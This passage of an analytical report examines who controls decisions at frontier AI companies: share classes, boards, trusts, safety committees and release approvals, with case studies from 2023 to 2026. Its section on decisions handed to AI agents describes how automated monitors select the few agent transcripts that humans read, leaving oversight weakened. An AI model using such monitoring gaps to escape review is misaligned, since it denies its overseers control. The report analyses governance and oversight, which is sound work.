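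If the other 49.9% of general votes were spread among thousands of small investors, the HHI would be 0.25, the same as for four equal holders, but the founders' company would still have a Banzhaf index of 1. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, selling more Class A stock does not dilute the 50.1%. Large purchases at the listing therefore could not reduce it. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google bought about $10 billion of stock and Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, bought about $1 billion. If they received Class N shares, as business partners mostly do, they gained no ordinary votes.

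A majority of the continuing founders, currently four of seven, decides how to vote the 50.1%. If they can't reach a majority, the votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders, according to Popular AI. If one founder left and the other six split evenly, ordinary investors would decide.

The founders' majority doesn't let them elect most of the board, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' company can decide who fills the other three seats. The trust started with much less power. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a plan for it to choose one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. If directors vote with whoever chose them, the trust can't pass anything alone until the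 third stage, when its three directors can pass any measure without the other two.

A vacant board seat can change voting power as much as a new share class can. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when one of the trust's four seats had been vacant since May. The six remaining directors were three from the trust, an investors' representative, chief executive Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the company's president. If Dario Amodei had no conflict of interest, his side won ties, so he effectively had two votes out of seven. His vote was needed in 20 of the possible winning groups and each other director's in 8, which gave him a Banzhaf index of one third. With all seven seats filled, it would have been one seventh. The vacancy also left the trust's directors without a majority.

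Under Delaware law, a company's board normally appoints and removes its chief executive. Any four of Anthropic's seven directors could dismiss Dario Amodei, so the trust's four directors could do it without the founders' agreement. If those four refused, the trustees could replace them. That would take three trustees if they decide by simple majority, but the trust agreement was not public in early October. loops says the trustees elect their own successors, so outsiders may have no say in who they are.

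Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely. Before the listing, loops found no provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders override the trust, though the unpublished trust agreement may have contained one. The new share classes thus seem to have strengthened the founders' position, both in general votes and against the trust.

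That position is temporary. Once most founders have left and their Class F stock is gone, the board will split into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* notes that companies once commonly used such staggered terms to resist hostile takeovers. With seven seats divided two, two and three, an investor who won every seat contested in one year would need a second election to gain a majority.

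### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI separates ownership from control differently. OpenAI Group, the company that builds and sells the models, is a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated mission as well as its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company restructured in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of its equity, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

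These percentages are a poor guide to who chooses the directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) gives the Foundation's board sole power to appoint them, through special Class N stock, and lets it remove them. Delaware News (2025) reports that the Delaware attorney general secured the same commitments. The Foundation would keep this power even if its 26% stake fell to 5%, as long as it held the Class N stock.

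OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, including Sam Altman. The company added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards in July 2026, and the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano in September. Christiano and Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, attend the Group's board meetings but cannot vote. If there have been no other changes, the Foundation has 11 directors and nine of them make up the Group's board, so 11 people hold the two boards' 20 seats.

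Five of the Group's nine directors can remove Altman as chief executive. But the other four, with Kolter and Christiano, would make up six of the Foundation's 11 directors, enough to replace the five and reinstate him. A dismissal is therefore secure only if six Foundation directors support it. If a conflict of interest barred Altman from the Foundation's vote, his supporters would be one short of a majority.

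The overlap weakens the Foundation as a check on the company. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the original restructuring plan, argues in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them is effectively meaningless. The agreement with California required a second Foundation-only director within a year. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that condition, but two directors out of 11 can't outvote the rest.

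Shareholders have a smaller power to remove Group directors. Not For Private Gain found that removal takes a two-thirds vote, and that shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, which is three people on a board of nine. If votes still matched the October 2025 stakes, the Foundation, with 26%, would need allies with a little over 7% to block such a vote. But shareholders can't choose the replacements, so this power is better suited to punishing directors than to taking over the board.

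OpenAI may soon change its share structure too. It disclosed in June 2026 that it had filed confidentially for a public listing, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation must approve any new shares that can elect directors, and it must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to give up its right to appoint directors. The notice gives the state time to go to court, but the state has no vote on the decision. A majority of the Foundation's board, six people if it still has 11 members, could therefore consent to ending the Foundation's control.

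### Who can remove a chief executive?

At the other developers, who has the right to decide depends mostly on whether founders kept shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg had about 60% of Meta's votes in 2025 but a much smaller share of its equity. Elon Musk had nearly four-fifths of SpaceX's votes, according to the company's earlier filings with the US communications regulator. Larry Page and Sergey Brin each had roughly a quarter of Alphabet's votes, and together had just over half. Microsoft gives every share one vote, and no shareholder had as much as 10% of the votes.

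Among Chinese developers, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, controlled about 84% of the company, according to corporate records that journalists examined in early 2025. At Alibaba, by contrast, a partnership of senior managers, with 17 members in mid-2025, nominates most of the directors. Shareholders vote on the nominees, but if they reject one, the partnership can appoint someone else until the next annual meeting. Changing this right takes 95% of the votes cast, so slightly more than 5% can block the change.

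| Developer | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can replace those people | Smallest group at the top | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 of 9 Group directors | Foundation board | 6 of 11 directors | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | 4 of 7 directors | Trust for four seats, founders' company for three | 3 of 5 trustees, if they decide by majority | November 2026 |
| Alphabet | Majority of directors | Page and Brin together | 2 people | 2025 |
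| Meta | Majority of directors | Zuckerberg | 1 person | 2025 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Majority of directors | Musk | 1 person | Before its planned listing |
| Microsoft | Majority of directors | Shareholders | No small group | 2025 |
| Alibaba | Majority of directors | Partnership nominates most, shareholders elect | 9 of 17 partners, plus shareholders | 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Board or owners | Liang | 1 person | Early 2025 |

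Zuckerberg, Musk and Liang control the votes at the companies they run, so nobody inside those companies can permanently remove them without their consent. Altman and Amodei, the two chief executives who have complained most publicly about concentrated power, can both be removed without their consent, though that doesn't make dismissal easy. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, and he was back four days later.

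Alphabet's row is uncertain because it depends on how the other shareholders vote. Page, Brin and the other shareholders would each have a Banzhaf index of one third if the others all voted as one block, because any two of the three would then have a majority. In practice thousands of shareholders rarely vote the same way, so the founders have more power than that. But either founder could still lose a vote if the other founder and enough of the remaining shareholders opposed him.

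SpaceX's row could need correcting for a different reason. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the company had begun presenting its shares to investors ahead of a listing. New shares with one vote each would only slowly dilute Musk's nearly four-fifths of the votes, but a change in the share classes could immediately strengthen or weaken his rights.

### Who can approve or stop a release?

Directors seldom vote on individual models, so the more relevant rules are in the safety frameworks that developers publish. These set out how developers test for dangerous capabilities and who decides what to do about the results.

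At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can then halt the release, even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

How many people it takes to release a model at OpenAI depends on a contract that the company has not published. Under the California agreement, the committee gets "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security, and the authority to halt releases. OpenAI named four committee members in September 2024, and the counts here assume that there are still four and that they decide by majority. If every release needs the committee's approval, the deciding set is four people, Altman and three members, and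 two members can block a release by withholding their support. If releases go ahead unless the committee objects, the deciding set is Altman alone, and three members have to act to stop him.

The committee has used its authority. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. Rosenbacke and colleagues want evidence that somebody has used or tested a stop, so by their standard this is better than a written rule alone. But OpenAI has not explained which decisions it counts as "safety and security", so the limits of the committee's authority are unknown.

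OpenAI also has two overlapping frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging when a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, which OpenAI wrote to comply with Californian and European rules, lacks these provisions. Not For Private Gain points out that breaking the newer framework exposes OpenAI to penalties under California law. Outsiders may therefore find it harder to enforce the older framework, which has the stronger stopping rule. The older framework also predates the restructuring, so it doesn't mention that the committee now belongs to the Foundation or that it can halt a release.

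It is harder to establish who has the right to decide at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board on such decisions. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, although it receives advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer", and required them to inform the board and the trust. Under those rules, the deciding set has two members, either of whom can block a decision.

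The officer's veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace the officer. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in 2024, is also a co-founder with one of the seven votes in the founders' company, so he is harder to replace than an ordinary employee. But his being a founder also means that both people who approve a release are founders. Neither of them sits on the board's safety and risk committee, whose two members come from outside Anthropic: Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

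The remaining frameworks mostly name bodies or ranks instead of people. In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind's framework required internal councils to approve its response to a dangerous capability, Microsoft's let executive officers or their delegates decide on deployment, and Meta's gave that decision to a leadership team. xAI's assigned "risk owners" to particular dangers. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek had published a comparable document naming who approves a release.

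At almost every company, the chief executive can stop a release without anyone else's agreement, so the ordinary blocking set has one member and is not very informative. It is more useful to count who could stop a release that the chief executive wants.

| Developer | Who approves, by the published rules | Deciding set | Who can stop it against the chief executive's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman or a designate | 1, or 4 if the committee must approve | 3 committee members, or 2 if it must approve |
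| Anthropic | Chief executive and scaling officer (2025 policy) | 2 | The scaling officer, or 4 of 7 directors |
| Google | Internal councils | Size not stated | Majority of Alphabet's directors |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or delegates | Size not stated | Majority of directors |
| Meta | Leadership team | 1 in effect, Zuckerberg | Majority of directors, whom he can replace |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Not stated | 1 in effect, Musk | Majority of directors, whom he can replace |
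| Alibaba | Not stated | Unknown | Majority of directors |
| DeepSeek | Not stated | 1 in effect, Liang | Nobody inside the company |

The rules for starting a large training run are even less detailed. OpenAI's committee oversees "model development and deployment", which presumably includes training, and the Preparedness Framework can stop further development. But the framework acts on test results, so it can apply only once there is a model to test, after the company has committed the money and chips. Budget rules, which companies rarely publish, would show more about who authorises the run.

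According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei and Altman both promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access in September 2026. Still, outsiders can usually examine a model but not stop it. OpenAI is a partial exception. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene if the safety committee failed, for commercial reasons, to halt a dangerous release. Intervention would be slow compared with the pace of a release, and it would probably need a court's agreement.

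These counts supply the number of people who decide inside each company, which the step from companies to people was missing. When the five American frontier laboratories are weighted by their shares of computing power, the effective number of people who approve releases is 4.9. This counts one approver each at OpenAI, Meta and xAI and two at Anthropic, and assumes one at Google. The effective number of people who ultimately choose the directors is 11.8, counting OpenAI's 11 Foundation directors, Anthropic's five trustees, Page and Brin, Zuckerberg, and Musk.

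Both figures fit the claim that a few people decide, but both are imprecise. They exclude China, where at least one developer has a single controlling owner. They also rest on the assumption that the trustees and Foundation directors can choose whomever they like, but Anthropic's founders and employees can overrule the trust, and OpenAI's directors have legal duties to its mission.

### What the documents leave out

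Private agreements can change any of these counts. Before its listing, Anthropic had an unpublished voting agreement that loops thinks might bind the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. If it did, the other parties to the agreement held some of the trust's power. A separate investors' rights agreement, also private, probably gave the investors' representative further powers. OpenAI hasn't released the September 2024 resolution that defines the safety committee's authority, or the contract that requires the company to provide staff and resources to the Foundation. Without staff, a committee of part-time directors may have too little information to know when to halt a release, even if it has full authority to do so.

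Side letters, which are private promises to a particular investor, are harder still to detect because a charter doesn't have to mention them. A side letter might give an investor with no votes the right to refuse a merger or a new share issue. That investor would be a blocking set of one for that decision but would have a Banzhaf index of zero in every shareholder vote.

Delegation can move decisions away from the person who formally has the right to make them. If Altman lets a deputy approve all but the largest releases, there may be hundreds he never sees. He keeps the formal right because he can withdraw the deputy's authority, but the deputy makes most of the choices. Microsoft's "executive officers or their delegates" could be three people or thirty, and the number could change without anyone revising the framework.

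States can override all of these arrangements. Since August 2023, China has required developers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering them to the Chinese public. For such a service, the regulator is a blocking set by itself, whoever owns the company. A state can also gain voting power as a shareholder. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. If the board decides by majority, that seat has a Banzhaf index of 1/3, compared with almost nothing for 1% of the shares. The index may still understate the state's power if the other directors don't feel free to outvote the government.

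In the United States, officials have more often used indirect powers, such as export licences, government contracts and lawsuits. The attorneys general have power over OpenAI only because it began as a charity, and they have no equivalent agreement with Meta or SpaceX. A federal agency has no vote on a company's board, but its threat to cancel a contract may change how the directors vote.

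## Tracing who settled actual decisions

A charter can give a board the right to dismiss a chief executive, but only an actual dismissal shows whether the decision would last. Tracing decisions means identifying who settled each one and comparing those people with those who had the formal right to decide.

### Drawing the sample

The method Dahl used in New Haven needs only small changes to work for an AI company. The researcher first lists everything that required one type of decision over a fixed period, such as every model that entered pre-release testing in 2026, every training run above a certain cost, or every government request for access. The list should come from records the company keeps regardless of the outcome, such as test logs, budgets or meeting agendas, because a list of released models would leave out every model that somebody stopped. The researcher then picks cases from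 the list at random, before finding out how any of them ended.

For each decision, the researcher asks who proposed it, who had the right to refuse, who objected, whom the decider overruled, and who had a stake or relevant knowledge but was never consulted. Comparing the answers with the charter may reveal people who settled decisions without any right to do so, as well as people who had a right of refusal and never used it. The second finding is harder to interpret, because those people may have agreed with every decision or given up trying to block any.

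Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record much of this before they act. The record would cover who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it, whether anyone could still stop and undo it, and what happened afterwards. It would help researchers a great deal, but it omits who first proposed the decision and who was never consulted, which are the most important entries for detecting the kind of agenda control that Bachrach and Baratz described.

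A short run of decisions without a veto proves little. If a safety officer overrules the chief executive in a fraction r of all decisions, the chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no such case is

$$P(0)=(1-r)^n$$

If an officer prevails in one decision out of ten, a random sample of 20 decisions has a 12% chance of including none of the decisions in which the officer prevailed. A researcher who finds no veto in 60 decisions can be fairly confident that the true veto rate is below 5%.

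### What famous disputes leave out

Nobody outside the companies has a sample like this, so most arguments about who is in charge rely on a few famous disputes. Suppose a chief executive makes 1,000 proposals. Staff object to 50 and defeat 10. Journalists report eight of the defeats, because defeats are more newsworthy, but only four of the 40 proposals that went through despite objections. Someone relying on press reports would conclude that the chief executive loses two-thirds of the time, when the real figure is 1%.

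The 1% could instead understate the staff's influence. An executive who expects a revolt may never make the proposal, and a list of proposals would not show this.

A famous dispute is still good evidence that something is possible. If staff once reversed a board's decision, staff can do that under some conditions, though one case doesn't establish how often they do.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the board's six members made the decision: chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman and the chairman, Greg Brockman. A majority required four votes, so any one of the four could have prevented the dismissal by refusing.

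Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and the board gave it almost no warning of the dismissal. Late on 19 November, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered Altman and Brockman a new research group to lead. The next day OpenAI's employees released a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Investors were also pressing for Altman's return. Employees had a financial motive as well as any loyalty they felt, because the dismissal put in doubt an upcoming sale of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

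Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. The board undoubtedly had the right to remove him, but people it had not consulted reversed the decision in four days.

It is hard to say whether the employees' threat to leave or Microsoft's offer of jobs was decisive. Employees wrote in their letter that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, which made their threat believable. But Microsoft's offer would have mattered much less if only Altman and Brockman had accepted it. Probably neither was enough without the other, in which case Microsoft and most of the staff formed a blocking set even though they had no votes.

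The directors did get concessions in return. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, Altman accepted an outside investigation, and D'Angelo stayed on the new board. The law firm WilmerHale investigated and concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Altman then rejoined the board.

Sutskever gave more detail in October 2025, when he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, and that much of its material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had not expected employees to feel strongly about it either way. He also testified that, during the days when Altman was out, the handful of directors briefly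 discussed merging two of the leading developers, which would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. The Information and Reuters reported the board's approach to Anthropic within days of the dismissal, which supports his account of the merger talks. His account of other people's motives deserves some caution because he was a party to the quarrel.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about other kinds of decision, because employees who can save a popular leader may be unable to stop that leader from releasing a model. OpenAI's staff wanted to keep their chief executive, and a rich company was ready to hire them all. The Google employees who resigned over the Pentagon agreement in 2026 were opposing their management, and the agreement survived.

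### The call to slow down in September 2026

The push for a slower pace began among employees. In July 2026, 1,386 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Sutskever, who signed by name. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, and wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

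On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve its models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Amodei did not ask for a halt and expected progress to "still seem fast". *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises the plan as placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching a global agreement that includes China.

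Altman replied within hours that "we need to pace the frontier", and Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

President Trump rejected the idea almost as quickly, calling it a "sick conspiracy" on 14 September and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech observed that neither Altman nor Musk had said anything more to defend the position they had endorsed.

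On 29 September, Trump and technology executives met at the White House and signed a one-page accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the signatories as Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk, and Brockman, who signed as OpenAI's president. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

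*Trump releases AI accord with tech executives* (Singh, 2026) lists the accord's four commitments. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. None of the four commitments concerns the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

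Trump called the accord "morally binding", meaning that nobody can enforce it. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised to.

The follow-up has produced deadlines, but the steps are still voluntary. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In December the six companies agreed with this task force to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White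 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

### A few people, or nobody?

The events of September 2026 can support either conclusion about how concentrated these decisions are. Seven people settled the text of a national commitment on AI safety, which seems to show a very small group making the decisions. Yet several of them had just said publicly that AI development was moving too fast, and they left the White House without an agreement to slow it.

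Some of the confusion comes from treating a company's pace and the whole frontier's pace as one decision. A company can change its own pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and Altman said the next day that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". OpenAI also put off its stock market listing for the year while it continued its safety work. So when executives say that none of them can slow down alone, they must mean the frontier and not their own companies.

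The pace of the frontier is different because it takes nearly everyone. Seven developers made the 20 most capable models of 2025. If a slowdown needs all seven, the deciding set is seven developers and any one of them can block it. Suppose each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others:

$$P(\text{all 7 agree})=0.9^7\approx 0.48$$

If six of the seven companies were enough, the chance would rise to 85%. So the number of companies that could refuse without preventing a slowdown matters about as much as how willing each one is. This calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, which is a poor assumption given that Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay within hours. But agreeing in public is easy, and a company's willingness would only really be tested when it had to give up a training run.

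Governments can block a slowdown too. Trump had rejected the idea before the meeting and said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Amodei thinks that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that broader global agreement is unlikely. Chinese developers did not sign the accord, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, which own more of the world's AI chips than any company except Google.

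A more sceptical explanation is that the executives could have agreed to slow down but did not want to badly enough. Karpf points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Critics in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) warn that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as others are trying to catch up. Neither point proves bad faith, since someone can sincerely believe in a policy that also benefits them.

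Drafts of the accord would help settle this. If an early version contained a limit on pace and someone removed it, that person had power over the outcome. If nobody ever wrote one because everyone knew Trump would refuse, he prevailed without acting. It would help even more if a company offered in writing to slow down by a stated amount, provided that named competitors did the same and allowed checks. The competitors that refused would be the blocking set.

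For now, the evidence suggests that a small group can decide on internal controls, and that each member of a somewhat larger group, including at least two governments, can prevent a general slowdown. Amodei seems to have reached a similar view of his own position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turns to principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five, including a speed limit to prevent AI systems from fully taking over development of their successors. A law could bind every developer in the country that passes it, which no chief executive can do.

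### The defence department and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, now also called the Department of War, is a better test of who prevails, because both sides stated in advance what they wanted. In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to comply.

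In a statement on 26 February, Amodei said the department had threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to force the company to drop its restrictions. He replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". The next day, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the department up to six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation.

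OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. Altman said it ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After criticism, he admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance a few days later.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and one version of the designation, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for speaking out. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second version, which rested on a different law, while it considered the case.

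Who prevailed depends on the decision:

| Decision | Who wanted what | Result by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's terms of use | The department wanted two restrictions removed | Anthropic kept them |
| Whether the government buys Claude | Anthropic wanted to remain a supplier on its terms | Trump and Hegseth ordered agencies to stop; a judge blocked Trump's order |
| Whether the supply-chain label applies | Anthropic wanted both versions suspended | One suspended, one in force |
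| Whether another developer would supply the department | The department wanted a replacement | OpenAI agreed, with limits of its own |

A contract needs both sides to agree, so the deciding set for government access includes at least one person in the company and one in the government. Neither Anthropic nor the department could force the other to sign, but only the department could punish a refusal. The department could also turn to other developers, though it would have had much less choice if all the leading developers had insisted on the same two restrictions.

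The public documents identify Amodei as the person who refused but don't show whether he needed anyone's agreement. Anthropic's board or its trust may have approved the refusal in advance, or may have learned of it when everyone else did, so his signature doesn't establish that he decided alone.

Some dealings between them continued after the breach. Amodei signed the White House accord seven months later. Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations for the department, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the December deadlines with Anthropic and the other companies.

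### Ordinary decisions

Most decisions at a frontier developer involve no ultimatum, and outsiders usually learn only the result. For example, Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic first gave access to Mythos, one of its most capable models, only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June. Choosing which banks can use a powerful model first is a considerable power, yet there is no public account of who drew up the list or whether anyone objected. There is also no public account of who decided to halt the OpenAI model on 28 September. It may have been the safety committee, Altman or an engineer with an alarming test result, and each would imply a different distribution of power.

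A leaked draft made one government decision easier to trace. In May 2026 Politico published a planned executive order that would have given officials 90 days to review powerful models. Trump was due to sign it later that month but postponed. According to a consultant cited by PPC Land, the delay followed pushback from the industry and from David Sacks. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the review to 30 days. According to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026), taking part is voluntary, so a developer can release a model without showing it to officials first.

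Trump had the formal authority throughout and signed the weaker version. If the consultant is right, a few people outside the government had enough influence to change the terms before he signed, but this explanation depends on one person's account. Without the leak, the change would not have been visible, and the record would show only a 30-day review that everyone involved publicly welcomed.

### Decisions handed to AI agents

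So far the decision-makers have all been people. Developers now also use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for much of their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, divides this delegation into doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do.

Hands-on research and engineering is the most automated part of frontier AI development, and decision-making is the least. Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase, and about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. People still set the overall direction, and senior decision-makers such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still make the important choices about whether to go ahead.

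Pistillo and colleagues are less consistent about how fast this is changing. Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues take this to mean that agents increasingly make safety assessments and deployment decisions, but later in the report they state that people still control release approvals. Leading a research task is different from approving a release, so although the figure is good evidence that agents run more projects, it is poor evidence that they decide on releases. It also comes from Anthropic's voluntary reporting, and other companies use different measures.

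In review, effective authority may be moving from people to AI systems without any change in the rules. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. The monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand. Staff keep the right to investigate anything, but AI systems choose nearly everything staff see. A manager who approves a model because the monitors found nothing serious is making the final decision on evidence the monitors selected.

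The same can happen with research direction. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction. If agents also begin to propose directions, a person may keep approving each one with less and less influence over the choice.

The number of proposals a reviewer approves doesn't show whether they have real control over the decisions. Someone who accepts 198 of 200 proposals may have seen 198 good ones, or may be approving them with little scrutiny. A company could test this by mixing in some proposals with known flaws and recording how many the reviewer catches. If reviewers miss most of the flaws, people still have formal authority over those decisions but have lost much of their effective authority. According to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier companies expect agents to be able to run the entire process, including making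 the decisions, between 2027 and 2028.

### Estimates by type of decision

The table combines the published rules with the cases above. The ranges are judgements rather than measurements, and they are wide where no company has published how it decides. The numbers refer to people unless the table names organisations.

| Decision | Deciding set | Smallest group, apart from the chief executive, that could stop it | Confidence |
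|---|---|---|---|
| Research direction in one company | 3–20 senior managers and researchers | 1–5 who control chips or budgets | Low |
| A large training run | 2–10, plus the main chip suppliers | 1 large supplier, or a majority of directors | Low |
| Release of a model | 1–4 | 1–3 at OpenAI and Anthropic; elsewhere usually a majority of directors, if anyone | Medium for OpenAI and Anthropic, low for the rest |
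| Safety thresholds | 2–10 | 1–6 | Low |
| A government's access to a model | 2–4, with at least one on each side | 1 senior official | High for US contracts |
| One company's own pace | 1–5 | A majority of directors, where no founder controls the votes | Medium |
| The pace of the whole frontier | 5–10 developers, probably with the US and Chinese governments | 1–2 developers, or 1 government | Low for the deciding set, medium for the blocking set |
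| Dismissal of a chief executive whom no founder's votes protect | 4–6 directors | Most of the staff, if another employer will take them | Medium, from one case |

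## Comparison with nuclear, biological and climate research elites

An estimated one to four people can release a frontier model, but it is hard to say how unusual that is without a comparison. Nuclear physicists, molecular biologists, influenza virologists and climate researchers have all formed small circles of experts whose work carried high stakes, and records or published studies show at least roughly who decided what in each.

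### Making the cases comparable

A fair comparison matches decisions of the same type. Building the hydrogen bomb resembles starting a large training run, because both commit large sums to a more powerful system. Publishing the details of a dangerous virus resembles releasing a model's weights, because neither can be undone. A pause in genetic experiments resembles a slowdown across frontier AI development, because both need rivals to agree. Writing an international climate report has no close match in AI, and the nearest is setting safety thresholds.

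The comparison should also match people with people and organisations with organisations. Each case can then be compared on four points: how many people decided, who outside the group could refuse, whether the public could see a record at the time, and how easily others could join. These are all famous cases, so, like OpenAI's 2023 crisis, they are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens.

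Calculating one Gini coefficient for each field would be quicker, but, as with the makers of AI models, the result would depend on who is counted. Suppose that k people share a decision equally, and that n people count as possible deciders. Then

$$G = 1-\frac{k}{n}$$

In 1945 an eight-member committee advised the US president on the atomic bomb. Assuming its members had equal influence, the Gini coefficient of that influence is 0 if only they are counted, the same as in an election where every adult votes, but 0.99999994 if all 140 million Americans of the time are counted.

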